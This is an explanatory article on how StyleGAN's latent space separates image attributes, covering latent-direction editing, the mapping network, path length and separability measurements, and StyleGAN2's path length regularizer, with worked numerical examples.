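# Disentanglement in StyleGAN and the unsupervised discovery of latent directions

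## Image generators, latent codes and what disentanglement means

StyleGAN is a family of neural networks that generate images, best known for photorealistic portraits of people who do not exist. Researchers at Nvidia published the first version in 2018. Each image starts from a list of random numbers, called its latent code. Some simple changes to the code alter one recognisable property of the image, such as the pose of a head, the age of a face or the direction of the light, and leave most of the rest unchanged. This separation of properties is called disentanglement, and it arises even though nobody labelled those properties in the training images. It raises the question of why a network trained only to make convincing pictures should separate properties at all, and the practical question of how to find the right changes to the code without labels.

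### Generative adversarial networks

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN). *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) proposed the basic design, in which two networks train against each other. The generator G takes a latent code z, a vector of random numbers usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and computes an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and estimates the probability that the image came from the training set. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police.

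In one step of training, the program draws a small batch of real images x and a small batch of codes z, runs the codes through G, and feeds both sets of images to D. It then adjusts the parameters of D to lower the cost

J = −½ E[log D(x)] − ½ E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E stands for an average. This cost is low when D outputs values near 1 for real images and near 0 for generated ones. In the same step the program adjusts the parameters of G so that D(G(z)) rises. The simplest cost for the generator is −J, but this leaves G with almost no gradient to learn from whenever D rejects its images with confidence, so Goodfellow describes a more practical alternative, −½ E[log D(G(z))].

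If G and D could be any functions, the game would have a unique solution, in which the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and D outputs ½ everywhere. But as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, the classical conditions for global convergence fail when both players are neural networks, and a trained generator may cover only part of the variety in its training set.

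The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is the usual measure of how closely a generator's images match real ones. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. Inception, a pretrained image classifier, computes features for real and generated images, and the FID compares the means m, m′ and covariances C, C′ of the two sets of features by the formula ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½). Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets of features have the same mean and covariance, though they may differ in other ways.

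Neither cost function contains a term for pose, age or any other attribute. Goodfellow notes that the generator's cost does not refer to the training images directly, since G receives all information about them through D. Training may therefore produce an orderly latent space but does not require one, and an impossibility theorem about learning from unlabelled data rules out any general guarantee that it will.

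### Editing an image by moving its code

Nearby codes give similar images. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), Radford, Metz and Chintala trained a generator on photographs of bedrooms and moved step by step from one random code to another. Every image along the way looked like a plausible bedroom, and in one sequence a windowless room slowly gained a giant window.

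This suggests a way to edit. Take a code z, choose a direction n (a vector of length 1 in the latent space), and compute

z_edit = z + αn.

The size of α sets the strength of the edit, and its sign sets which way it goes. If n is a direction for age, G(z + αn) shows an older face for positive α and a younger one for negative α, and the same n should work for every starting face. Large values of α are risky because they can move the code into a region where the generator has had almost no training. When z is standard Gaussian, its coordinate along any fixed direction is a standard normal variable, so fewer than one code in a million has a coordinate more than 5 from zero. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, found that beyond this distance the edited face no longer looked like the same person.

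A factor of variation is an attribute that varies across the images in a dataset, such as head pose, hair colour or the presence of glasses. A latent space is disentangled if each factor has its own direction or linear subspace that controls it without changing the others. If a step along one direction changes several factors together, those factors are entangled.

For example, Shen and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.38 between the directions for "older" and "wears glasses" in the Progressive GAN, a face generator that predates StyleGAN. Moving the code of a young face without glasses by α = 3 along the age direction therefore also moves it by 3 × 0.38 = 1.14 along the glasses direction. That is more than a standard deviation and can be enough to add glasses to the face.

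The same paper gives an exact condition for disentanglement under the simplifying assumption that each attribute's score is linear in the code: sᵢ = λᵢ(nᵢ · z), where nᵢ is the attribute's direction and λᵢ is a positive constant. If z is a standard Gaussian, the covariance of two scores is λᵢλⱼ(nᵢ · nⱼ). The paper calls the attributes disentangled if and only if the covariance of every pair of different scores is zero, which requires the directions to be perpendicular.

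This condition can conflict with the training data. The generator had learned from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits in which older men are more likely to wear glasses. To reproduce this set faithfully, a generator must also reproduce the correlation, and under the linear assumption it can do so only with directions that are not perpendicular. Measurements across 500,000 generated faces fit this explanation. Age and glasses had a correlation of 0.35, and the cosine between their directions was 0.38. For age and gender, the correlation was 0.42 and the cosine was 0.49. Entanglement in this sense need not be a failure of training, and a more faithful generator with a Gaussian code would still have it. StyleGAN's mapping network loosens this constraint by turning z into an intermediate code w that need not be Gaussian.

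### Principal components, singular values and the Jacobian

Most methods that look for directions without labels rest on a few pieces of standard mathematics.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in a cloud of points and ranks them by how widely the points spread along each one. For example, the four points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have a covariance matrix with 2.5 in both diagonal entries and 1.5 in the other two. The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the vectors that it stretches without turning. They point along (1, 1), where the variance is 4, and (1, −1), where it is 1, so the first component accounts for 80 per cent of the total variance. If two separate causes had spread the points along axes that were not perpendicular to each other, the components would in general be mixtures of the two causes, because PCA ranks directions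 by variance alone and keeps them perpendicular.

Singular values play a similar role for a matrix, viewed as a function that maps one vector to another. They measure how much the matrix stretches its input along certain perpendicular directions, and the largest is the greatest stretch in any direction. For example, the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) maps (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Its singular values are 3 and 1, and it maps a circle of radius 1 to an ellipse with half-axes of those lengths. In general, the singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, which here are 9 and 1, and the eigenvectors are the input directions.

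A generator is not a matrix, because its output does not change in proportion to its input. For very small steps, however, a matrix approximates it well, and that matrix is the Jacobian J, the table of first derivatives of every output with respect to every latent coordinate. Imagine a generator with two latent coordinates and only two pixels,

G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁² + z₂, z₁ + z₂²).

Its Jacobian has rows (2z₁, 1) and (1, 2z₂). At the code (1, 1) this is the matrix A above, so a step of length 0.1 along (1, 1) changes the image by about 0.3, and a step of the same length along (1, −1) changes it by about 0.1. At the code (0, 0) the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and both singular values equal 1, so no direction changes the image more than any other. A Jacobian therefore describes the generator only around one code, and the direction that changes one image most may change another very little. The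 face generators that Shen and colleagues studied have 512 latent coordinates and produce 1024 × 1024 pixels in three colours, so their Jacobians have 512 columns and about 3.1 million rows.

### Finding directions before 2020

The earliest method was arithmetic on codes. Radford and colleagues borrowed it from work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". In the version for faces, described in the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), the code for a man with glasses, minus that for a man without, plus that for a woman without, gives a woman with glasses. Single codes gave unstable results, so Radford and colleagues averaged the codes of three example faces for each concept. The same arithmetic on pixels produced only a noisy overlap of faces. They also built a "turn" vector from averaged codes of faces looking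 left and right, and could reliably change the pose of other faces with it. The evidence is a handful of pictures, with no measurements, but it was an early sign that a generator trained without labels could have usable directions.

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, replaced the hand-picked faces with an optimisation. They chose an edit that a few lines of code can perform on any image, such as a zoom, a shift or a change of colour, and looked for the direction n that minimises

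E[‖G(z + αn) − edit(G(z), α)‖²].

For a zoom, the program generates an image, crops its centre and enlarges the crop. It then adjusts n so that moving the code by αn gives an image as close as possible to that enlargement, on average over 20,000 codes. The program makes its own targets, so nobody has to label anything. Jahanian and colleagues also trained curved paths, in which a small network computes each step from the current position, and got similar results. This is some evidence that looking for straight directions is not too crude.

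The edits had limits, which seemed to come from the training photographs. In BigGAN, a generator for the thousand categories of the ImageNet collection, the same colour direction that turned red sports cars blue could not recolour fire engines, nearly all of which are red in the photographs. Across a sample of 100 categories, a direction tended to change a property further in categories where that property varied more in the training data. The correlation was 0.59 for brightness but only between 0.28 and 0.39 for shifts and zooms along straight paths, so variety in the data explains only part of the limits.

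Pixel arithmetic and cropping cannot make a face smile or grow old. For such attributes, Shen and colleagues returned to labels, which a second network supplied. Their method, InterFaceGAN, used an attribute detector trained on labelled celebrity photographs to score 500,000 generated faces for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and fitted a linear support vector machine to the codes of 70 per cent of them. This classifier places a flat boundary (a hyperplane) between two groups of codes. The direction n is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary.

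On the held-out clear-cut faces, the boundaries agreed with the detector in 95.6 to 100 per cent of cases. On the other 480,000 faces, which included doubtful ones, agreement ranged from 75.3 per cent for age to 90.3 per cent for pose. The second test is fairer, and it suggests that a flat boundary is only a decent approximation.

The fitted directions can also be used to reduce entanglement. To change age without affecting glasses, one subtracts from the age direction n₁ its component along the glasses direction n₂, which gives n₁ − (n₁ · n₂)n₂. The cosine between n₁ and n₂ is 0.38, so in the linear model a step of α times this new vector still changes the age score by 1 − 0.38² ≈ 0.86 of the original amount and does not change the glasses score. A correlation in the data therefore does not by itself prevent separate control. In the Progressive GAN, this method could age a face without changing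 its gender and add glasses without changing its age.

In StyleGAN, subtracting one direction's overlap with another worked on z but not on the intermediate code w, although edits in W were otherwise cleaner. The age direction in W was already almost perpendicular to the glasses direction, so there was hardly anything to subtract, yet moving along it still added glasses. Shen and colleagues conclude that the network had stored age and glasses together as one coupled style. Perpendicular directions therefore don't prove disentanglement, and one has to check what an edit does to the image.

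All of these methods require the user to know beforehand what to look for. Radford and colleagues picked their example faces by eye. Jahanian and colleagues' method needs a program that can perform the edit on pixels, which is easy to write for a zoom but very hard for a smile. InterFaceGAN needs a detector or many labels. Finding a direction that repairs botched images first required labelling 4,000 of them by hand. All three methods cannot find an attribute that nobody has thought to name or that nobody can simulate, however clearly the generator may have separated it.

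## StyleGAN's mapping network

A traditional generator, such as the Progressive GAN, takes the latent code z at its first layer, and later layers receive it only through earlier ones. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced the first StyleGAN, which puts a small network before the generator to turn z into an intermediate code w, then passes w to every layer. The discriminator and cost functions are unchanged, so training still doesn't explicitly reward separating attributes.

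### From z to an image

The mapping network f has eight fully connected layers. It maps the 512-dimensional vector z to a vector w = f(z) of the same size. The synthesis network g makes the image from w, so the whole generator is G(z) = g(f(z)).

The synthesis network works on feature maps, which are grids of numbers measuring how strongly a pattern occurs at each position in the image. A convolution computes each value in a new map as a weighted sum of the nearby values in all the old maps. The network has 18 layers, two at each of nine resolutions from 4 × 4 to 1024 × 1024, and a last step converts the final maps into red, green and blue values.

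The code w acts through the styles. For each layer, a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) turns w into a style y, which contains a scale aᵢ and an offset bᵢ for every feature map xᵢ of that layer. The layer applies them by adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN):

AdaIN(xᵢ, y) = aᵢ · (xᵢ − μ(xᵢ)) / σ(xᵢ) + bᵢ,

where μ(xᵢ) and σ(xᵢ) are the mean and standard deviation of the map over all its positions. Take a tiny feature map with the values 2, 2, 6 and 6. Its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 2, so normalization gives −1, −1, 1 and 1. With a scale of 3 and an offset of 1, the result is −2, −2, 4 and 4.

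If the map's input values were doubled to 4, 4, 12 and 12, the output would still be −2, −2, 4 and 4. This is why each style controls only one convolution. Its scales and offsets determine how much each feature map contributes to the next convolution, but the AdaIN operation after that convolution replaces the resulting means and spreads with its own. An earlier style still affects the patterns within the maps, but it can't set their overall strength further down the network. Karras and colleagues therefore expected a change to a few layers' styles to affect only certain aspects of the image. The styles of all layers together form the style space S, which *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) later compared with Z and W.

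Because w reaches every layer, the first layer no longer needs a code. Karras and colleagues replaced it with a learned constant, a 4 × 4 grid with 512 feature maps that is the same for every image. They tested this on FFHQ, their new collection of 70,000 portraits from the photo site Flickr, which varies more in age, ethnicity and background than CelebA-HQ. The FID barely changed, from 4.85 to 4.88.

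The remaining differences between images come from the noise inputs. After each convolution, the generator adds a grid of Gaussian noise to the feature maps, with a learned strength for each map. Many details in a portrait, such as single hairs, freckles and pores, have exact positions that are a matter of chance. A traditional generator has to compute these details from the code, which uses up capacity and often produces visibly repeated patterns.

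When Karras and colleagues generated the same face with 100 different sets of noise, the hair, the outlines and parts of the background varied, while the pose and the identity stayed the same. They explain that a style multiplies a whole feature map by one number, which suits properties of the whole image such as pose or lighting, whereas the noise is different at every pixel. If the generator used noise to set the pose, the pose would be inconsistent across the face, and the discriminator would penalise this. The division is less clear in other datasets. In pictures of cats, for example, the noise also moved the paws. In *Understanding Noise Injection in GANs*, Feng, Zhao and Zha (2020) thought it was still unclear why noise inputs work so well, and proposed a geometric explanation.

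### Style mixing and truncation

Mixing regularization prevents the network from relying on neighbouring layers having matching styles, which it could learn to do if all layers always received the same w during training. For a set share of the images generated during training, the program draws two latent codes, maps them to w₁ and w₂, and picks a random crossover point in the synthesis network. Layers before that point receive w₁, and the rest receive w₂.

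The effect of mixing during training appears when a trained network combines several codes in one image. Without mixing in training, the FID on FFHQ rose from 4.42 with one code per image to 17.41 with four. With mixing in 90 per cent of the training images, which became the standard setting, it rose from 4.40 to 9.03. Mixing had made the layers more independent of each other, but clearly not fully independent.

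Mixing also works as a way of editing. Karras and colleagues took most styles from one face and copied a subset from another:

- Copying the styles at resolutions of 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 brought over the pose, the face shape, the general hairstyle and any glasses.
- The styles at 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 carried smaller facial features, more of the hairstyle, and whether the eyes were open.
- From 64 × 64 upwards, the styles mainly carried the colour scheme and fine texture.

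This separation by scale requires neither labels nor a search for directions, but it is coarse. Pose and glasses change together, and two groups of layers affect hairstyle. GANSpace later combined the choice of layers with directions in W. *StyleGAN2 Distillation for Feed-forward Image Manipulation* (Viazovetskyi, Ivashkin and Kashin, 2020) describes a larger space, W+, in which every layer has its own w. Codes that reproduce a real photograph are easier to find in W+.

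A second operation on w trades variety for quality. Generators do badly on rare kinds of image, because they have seen few examples. The truncation trick avoids such cases by pulling each code towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ < 1.

At ψ = 0 every code gives the same average face. Karras and colleagues used ψ = 0.7 for their sample pictures but computed all FIDs without truncation. Negative values of ψ produce a kind of opposite face, in which viewpoint, age, hair length and glasses often flip. Truncation matters for judging edits because it keeps codes in the region where the generator works best. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the extended version of the study with labelled directions, applied truncation to the first eight layers in all its StyleGAN experiments.

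### Why W might be less entangled than Z

Karras and colleagues argue for the mapping network using a hypothetical training set that varies in masculinity and hair length but contains no long-haired men. A faithful generator must produce all the other combinations in the right proportions and no long-haired men. However, its input codes come from a fixed Gaussian distribution, which has no gap to match the missing combination.

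Suppose one coordinate of z alone controlled hair length and another alone controlled masculinity. Because the coordinates are independent, the probability of a long-haired man would be the product of the probabilities of long hair and of a man, which is greater than zero. Tilting the two directions towards or away from each other can reproduce a correlation, as it did for age and glasses in the Progressive GAN, but it cannot remove a combination altogether, because two linear scores of a Gaussian code take every combination of values with some probability unless their directions are parallel. The map from Z to the attributes must therefore be curved to exclude a combination such as long-haired men.

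A small example shows what the bend does to an edit. Let hair length h and masculinity m run from 0 to 1, with the data spread evenly over all combinations except those where both exceed ½. Let the code (z₁, z₂) be uniform on the unit square. The following map reproduces the data exactly:

h = ¾z₁ and m = z₂, if z₁ ≤ ⅔;

h = ½ + (3/2)(z₁ − ⅔) and m = ½z₂, if z₁ > ⅔.

Take a face with z₂ = 0.8 and increase z₁. The hair grows, and m stays at 0.8 until the hair passes medium length, where m drops to 0.4. A step along z₁ has changed both factors. (A neural network would make the drop a steep slope, since it computes a continuous function.)

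A mapping network f can carry out this calculation and output w = (h, m). The codes in W then fill an L-shaped region in which each factor has its own straight axis. This is possible because the density of W isn't fixed in advance but results from applying f to the Gaussian.

The argument shows that W can be disentangled where Z cannot, but not that training will disentangle it. The mapping network f and the synthesis network g together form one deep network, and the warping could occur in either. Karras and colleagues hypothesise that training favours a disentangled W because realistic images should be easier to synthesise from a disentangled code. They also note that the artificial datasets used in disentanglement research usually contain every combination of factors equally often, which hides the entanglement problem.

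### Path length and separability

To test the hypothesis on photographs, Karras and colleagues introduced two measures that require neither known factors nor a network that turns images back into codes.

Perceptual path length (PPL) measures how much the image changes as one moves from one code to another. In an entangled space, features can appear halfway that neither end has. *Disentangled Inference for GANs with Latently Invertible Autoencoder* (2019) showed such a case in StyleGAN, where the identity of the face changed considerably along a path through Z. The two versions of the metric are

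l_Z = E[ d(G(slerp(z₁, z₂; t)), G(slerp(z₁, z₂; t + ε))) / ε² ]

l_W = E[ d(g(lerp(w₁, w₂; t)), g(lerp(w₁, w₂; t + ε))) / ε² ],

where w₁ = f(z₁) and w₂ = f(z₂). Here lerp is the point a fraction t of the way along the straight line between two codes, and slerp is the same along an arc of a sphere, which suits the normalised codes in Z. The step ε is 0.0001. The distance d compares two images by the features that VGG16, a pretrained image classifier, computes from them, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. The average runs over 100,000 samples, and the program crops each image to the face first.

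Because d grows with the square of the difference between two images, the metric is an average of squared speeds. For small ε, the quantity averaged is close to ‖J(w₂ − w₁)‖², where J is the Jacobian of the weighted VGG16 features with respect to w. Suppose the image changes by 10 units in total along a path. If it changes at a steady pace, the speed is always 10 and the path scores 100. If all the change happens in one half of the path, the speed is 20 there and 0 elsewhere, and the path scores 200. An indirect route between the same two images also raises the score, because the image changes more in total.

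The full path length draws t at random between 0 and 1, while the endpoint version uses only t = 0 and t = 1. Karras and colleagues added the endpoint version because the full version is slightly biased in favour of Z. Even when W is well disentangled, it may contain regions where the generator has had no training. A straight line between two points in W can cross these regions, just as a line between two points of an L-shaped region can cross the missing corner.

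Linear separability tests whether a flat boundary in the latent space can split the images by an attribute. Karras and colleagues trained classifiers for the 40 labelled attributes of CelebA-HQ. They generated 200,000 images, dropped the half about which the classifier was least confident, and fitted a linear support vector machine to the other 100,000 codes. For attribute i, let Yᵢ be the classifier's label and Xᵢ the side of the boundary on which the code lies. The score is

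exp(Σᵢ H(Yᵢ | Xᵢ)),

where the conditional entropy H(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the side is known. Perfect separation of all 40 attributes gives 1. The exponential exaggerates differences. Scores of 10.78 and 3.79 correspond to an average remaining uncertainty of about 0.059 and 0.033 per attribute, on a scale where a coin toss has 0.69.

Both measures test whether the factors vary along straight lines. This is a weaker property than having perpendicular axes, as in the toy example, and neither measure shows whether the directions for different factors are perpendicular. If one multiplied every w by an invertible matrix and undid the multiplication inside the synthesis network, straight lines would remain straight, flat boundaries would remain flat, and l_W would not change.

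### The measurements on FFHQ

Karras and colleagues varied the depth of the mapping network and also put one in front of the traditional generator. Lower values are better in every column.

| Generator | Mapping layers | Space | Separability | Path length, full | Path length, endpoints | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0 | Z | 10.78 | 412.0 | 415.3 | 5.25 |
| Traditional | 8 | Z | 170.29 | 896.2 | 902.0 | 4.87 |
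| Traditional | 8 | W | 6.52 | 324.5 | 212.2 | 4.87 |
| Style-based | 0 | Z | 9.88 | 283.5 | 285.5 | 5.06 |
| Style-based | 1 | W | 6.81 | 219.9 | 209.4 | 4.60 |
| Style-based | 2 | W | 6.25 | 217.8 | 199.9 | 4.43 |
| Style-based | 8 | W | 3.79 | 234.0 | 195.9 | 4.40 |

The traditional generator provides the cleanest test because only the mapping network changes. Adding it made Z far worse, raising path length from 412.0 to 896.2 and separability from 10.78 to 170.29. In the new space W, both measures were better than in the original Z, at 324.5 and 6.52, and the images also improved. This is what one would expect if the mapping network takes over the bending from the synthesis network. Z can then become much more entangled because it no longer feeds the synthesis network directly.

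Comparing Z with W within one StyleGAN therefore overstates the mapping network's benefit. Alharbi and Wonka (2020), in *Disentangled Image Generation Through Structured Noise Injection*, reported a separability of 165.26 for StyleGAN's Z and 3.79 for its W. Most of that gap exists because the mapping network has made Z worse. A fairer comparison is between W and the style-based generator without a mapping network, which scored 9.88.

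In the same comparison, the style-based generator had a path length of 283.5 even without a mapping network, so nearly three quarters of the fall from 412.0 to 234.0 came from other changes. Its separability, at 9.88, was hardly better than the traditional generator's 10.78. One mapping layer lowered it to 6.81, two to 6.25 and eight to 3.79. Adding layers helped path length less. The endpoint version improved slowly, and the full version was slightly worse with eight layers than with one or two. The paper gives a single figure per metric for each design, so small differences mean little, such as full path lengths of 219.9 with one layer and 217.8 with two.

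### Noise, mixing and path length

The steps by which Karras and colleagues built the final generator also complicate the story. All the figures below are for W.

| Style-based generator | Separability | Path length, full | Path length, endpoints | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping and styles, constant input | 3.61 | 446.2 | 376.6 | 4.88 |
| With noise inputs | 3.54 | 200.5 | 160.6 | 4.42 |
| With noise and 50% mixing | 3.51 | 231.5 | 182.1 | 4.41 |
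| With noise and 90% mixing | 3.79 | 234.0 | 195.9 | 4.40 |

With the mapping network and styles but no noise, the full path length in W was 446.2, longer than the traditional generator's 412.0 in Z. Adding noise inputs reduced it to 200.5. Alharbi and Wonka found a similar effect in smaller generators for 256 × 256 images, where noise reduced the path length from 176.85 to 89.91 in W and from 546.06 to 280.58 in Z. The FID barely changed, from 10.40 without noise to 10.73 with it.

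A likely reason is that, without noise inputs, the generator must derive the position of every hair from w, so a small step in w rearranges the hair and increases the perceptual distance. Noise inputs make such details depend less on w. If that is right, much of the fall comes from removing fine detail from the code, and is weak evidence on whether pose and age now lie along straighter lines. The separability scores fit this explanation, since noise changed them only from 3.61 to 3.54.

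Mixing regularization, by contrast, lengthened the paths from 200.5 to 234.0. Karras and colleagues suspect that mixing makes it harder for W to encode factors that span several scales. Pose, for example, affects both the outline of a head and the fine shading of its skin, and a network that must handle two unrelated codes cannot easily treat these as one factor. So the ability to mix styles by scale makes factors somewhat harder to represent as straight directions through the whole of W.

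### Edits in Z and W

A shorter path is useful only if it improves edits. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen and colleagues fitted directions for labelled attributes in both Z and W of a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ. With small steps, edits in the two spaces looked much alike. With larger steps in Z, turning the head also changed the skin colour, and ageing a face also changed its shape and hair length. The same edits in W did not change these properties. Shen and colleagues also ran an attribute detector on 2,000 faces before and after editing, and again found that edits in W changed other attributes less. Since these tests compare Z and W within one generator, they share the bias that the mapping network makes Z worse.

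Almost all the directions in StyleGAN's W were perpendicular to one another. Unlike those in the Progressive GAN, they did not follow the correlations in the training data, as one would expect in a space with no prescribed density. But StyleGAN still coupled age and glasses, which shows that training may not separate two factors even when the space allows it. Shen and colleagues also caution that linear boundaries may be inaccurate in W, because its codes follow a more complicated distribution than a Gaussian.

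### Alternatives to the mapping network

If the learned density is what matters, other ways of learning one should work as well as a mapping network. *StyleGenes* (Ntavelis, Shahbazi and colleagues, 2023) removed the mapping network from StyleGAN2 and learned the codes directly. It split the 512-number code into short pieces, learned a bank of variants for each piece, and built every code by picking one variant per piece at random. With 64 pieces and 256 variants of each, this gives about 10¹⁵⁴ different codes. The FID on FFHQ was 5.11, compared with 5.3 with a mapping network.

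Ntavelis and colleagues also claim better disentanglement. When they predicted from the code whether a generated face had a given attribute, they were right in 90.23 per cent of cases, averaged over nine attributes, against 79.76 per cent for the mapping network. But the mapping network's score looks too low. Its accuracy for "male" was only 49.74 per cent, no better than chance, whereas Shen and colleagues separated clear-cut male and female faces well with a flat boundary in W. The prediction method may suit discrete codes better.

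The argument about long-haired men applies to the pieces as well as to the coordinates of z, because the program picks each piece independently. The generated faces showed correlations between attributes similar to those from a mapping network, so some attributes must share pieces.

Alharbi and Wonka changed the input differently, giving each cell of an 8 × 8 starting grid its own piece of random code. They added a few values shared by several or all cells, and used a separate code for styles in the later layers. The value shared by all cells came to control the pose, though training used no labels. At 256 × 256, the path length fell from StyleGAN's 280.58 to 93.05 in Z and from 89.91 to 49.14 in W, while the FID rose from 10.73 to 12.08. They consider some loss of quality unavoidable under this restriction.

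### Does image quality favour an untangled W?

The hypothesis about training rests on the claim that a disentangled code makes realistic images easier to produce. Karras and colleagues concluded from their results that the traditional design was "in every way inferior" to the style-based one, but this no longer holds for image quality. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) removed the mapping network, styles, noise inputs, mixing and other features from StyleGAN2, and the FID on 256 × 256 FFHQ images rose from 7.52 to 12.46. They then introduced a more stable loss function and modern convolutional layers, without restoring any of the removed features. The FID fell to 7.05 at roughly the same model size and reached 2.75 after full training, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

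A generator therefore does not need W to make very good faces. Huang and colleagues did not measure disentanglement, and they say their model is unsuitable for direct use in image editing because it lacks features for disentangled synthesis. Their result weakens the idea that good images depend on an untangled intermediate code, but it leaves open whether a generator with an intermediate code will tend to untangle it.

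StyleGAN's training curves fit the hypothesis less well. The generator reached full resolution after 8.4 million training images, and training continued to 25 million. Over that period, the FID slowly fell while the path length slowly rose. If realism and disentanglement supported each other throughout training, both measures should have fallen. Part of the rise may come from richer detail, which lengthens paths by itself, but Karras and colleagues took it as a sign that improving the images was making the representation more entangled. They asked whether this was unavoidable and suggested adding the path length to the training loss, an idea used in StyleGAN2 as path length regularization.

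## StyleGAN2's path length regularizer

Two generators can have the same FID and still differ visibly in quality. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) compared two generators of cat pictures in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, the paper that introduced StyleGAN2. Both had an FID of 8.53. Their precision (the share of generated images that resemble the training data) was 0.64 and 0.62, and their recall (the share of the training data that the generator can produce) was 0.28 and 0.29. Yet the second produced cat-shaped objects more often. Its perceptual path length (PPL) was 387, compared with 924 for the first. Two generators of cars, both with an FID of 3.27, had PPLs of 1485 and 437, and again the one with the lower PPL made better shapes.

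The pattern also appeared within a single generator. When Karras and colleagues computed a PPL for each image from small steps around its latent code, the images with low scores were mostly coherent and those with high scores were often malformed. They support these claims with sample pictures, not human ratings. In both pairs of generators, the better one was an early snapshot of StyleGAN2 and the worse one was the original StyleGAN, so they differed in more than smoothness.

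Karras and colleagues think FID misses the difference because classifiers trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape, so a misshapen cat with convincing fur can score well. This can't be the full explanation, since PPL also uses features from such a classifier.

Karras et al. hypothesise why smoothness and image quality are correlated. The discriminator penalises broken images during training, and the most direct way for the generator to improve may be to stretch the regions of latent space that give good images. This would squeeze the broken images into small regions where the output changes rapidly.

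For example, suppose a path of length 1 crosses one stretch of broken images. The image changes by 10 units within this stretch and by 10 on the rest of the path. If the broken stretch takes up 20 per cent of the path, the average squared speed is 10²/0.2 + 10²/0.8 = 625. If training shrinks the stretch to 5 per cent, the average becomes 10²/0.05 + 10²/0.95 ≈ 2,105. Random codes now give broken images a quarter as often, but the path length score has more than tripled.

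Karras and colleagues suspect that such distortions build up, disturb training and reduce the final quality. The correlation between PPL and quality fits this explanation but doesn't establish the cause. They looked for a penalty on uneven change rather than minimising PPL directly, because a generator that makes the same image from every code would have the lowest possible PPL.

### The penalty

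Path length regularization differs from the similarly named PPL metric. It is a term in the generator's training loss and measures change in raw pixel values, whereas PPL compares images by their VGG16 features and is used only to evaluate a generator. Karras and colleagues suggest replacing the pixel distance with a learned perceptual one in future work.

The aim is that a step of fixed size in W should change the image by a fixed, non-zero amount, whatever the starting point and direction. In terms of the Jacobian J of the synthesis network g, all singular values should be equal to each other and the same at every code. At full resolution J has about 1.6 billion entries, which is far too many to compute at every training step. The program tests J with random images instead:

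1. It draws a code z and computes w = f(z) and the image g(w).
2. It draws a noise image y, in which every pixel value is an independent standard Gaussian number.
3. It multiplies the two images value by value and adds up the products, which gives a single number, g(w) · y.
4. It computes the gradient of this number with respect to w. Since y does not depend on w, the gradient is Jᵀy.
5. It compares the length of this gradient with a target a and squares the difference.

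The penalty is the average of the result over codes and noise images:

E[(‖Jᵀy‖ − a)²].

The saving comes from the fourth step, where backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a neural network, finds all 512 components of Jᵀy in one backward pass without constructing J. In a two-pixel example, the generator is G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁² + z₂, z₁ + z₂²). For y = (1, 1), the product G · y is z₁² + z₂ + z₁ + z₂², and its gradient at the code (1, 1) is (3, 3), with length 4.24. For y = (1, −1), the gradient at the same code is (1, −1), with length 1.41. The lengths differ because this generator stretches some directions more than others.

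The target a is a running average of the lengths measured so far. At each update, the program keeps 99 per cent of the old value and adds 1 per cent of the new measurement. The penalty therefore evens out the lengths around whatever scale the network already has. With a fixed target, Karras and colleagues got less consistent results, which they attribute to the network spending the critical early part of training reaching that target.

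To save time, StyleGAN2 applies the penalty only at every eighth training step of the generator and multiplies it by eight to compensate. Karras and colleagues call this lazy regularization. They also use it for the discriminator, which has its own penalty on steep gradients at real images. They compute that penalty at every sixteenth step, with no loss of quality.

### Why equal singular values minimise the penalty

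Any matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. (Rotations here include reflections.) Rotating Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution, and rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so only the stretches matter. The squared length ‖Jᵀy‖² therefore has the same distribution as

σ₁²u₁² + σ₂²u₂² + … + σ₅₁₂²u₅₁₂²,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of J and the uᵢ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each uᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean Σσᵢ² and variance 2Σσᵢ⁴. For a given mean, the variance is smallest when all the singular values are equal.

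In a generator with only two latent coordinates, Jacobian singular values of 3 and 1 give a squared length with mean 9 + 1 = 10 and variance 2(81 + 1) = 164. Two singular values of √5 give the same mean but a variance of only 2(25 + 25) = 100. The penalty uses the length, not its square, but it is still larger when the singular values are unequal. With *a* set to the mean length, the penalty is about 2.89 for the unequal values and 2.15 for the equal ones.

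Even with equal singular values, some penalty remains in two dimensions because the length of y varies. In high dimensions it is very small compared with a². A standard Gaussian vector with 512 components has a length close to √512 ≈ 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so if every singular value is a/√512, ‖Jᵀy‖ is close to a for almost every noise image. This is the core of Karras and colleagues' proof.

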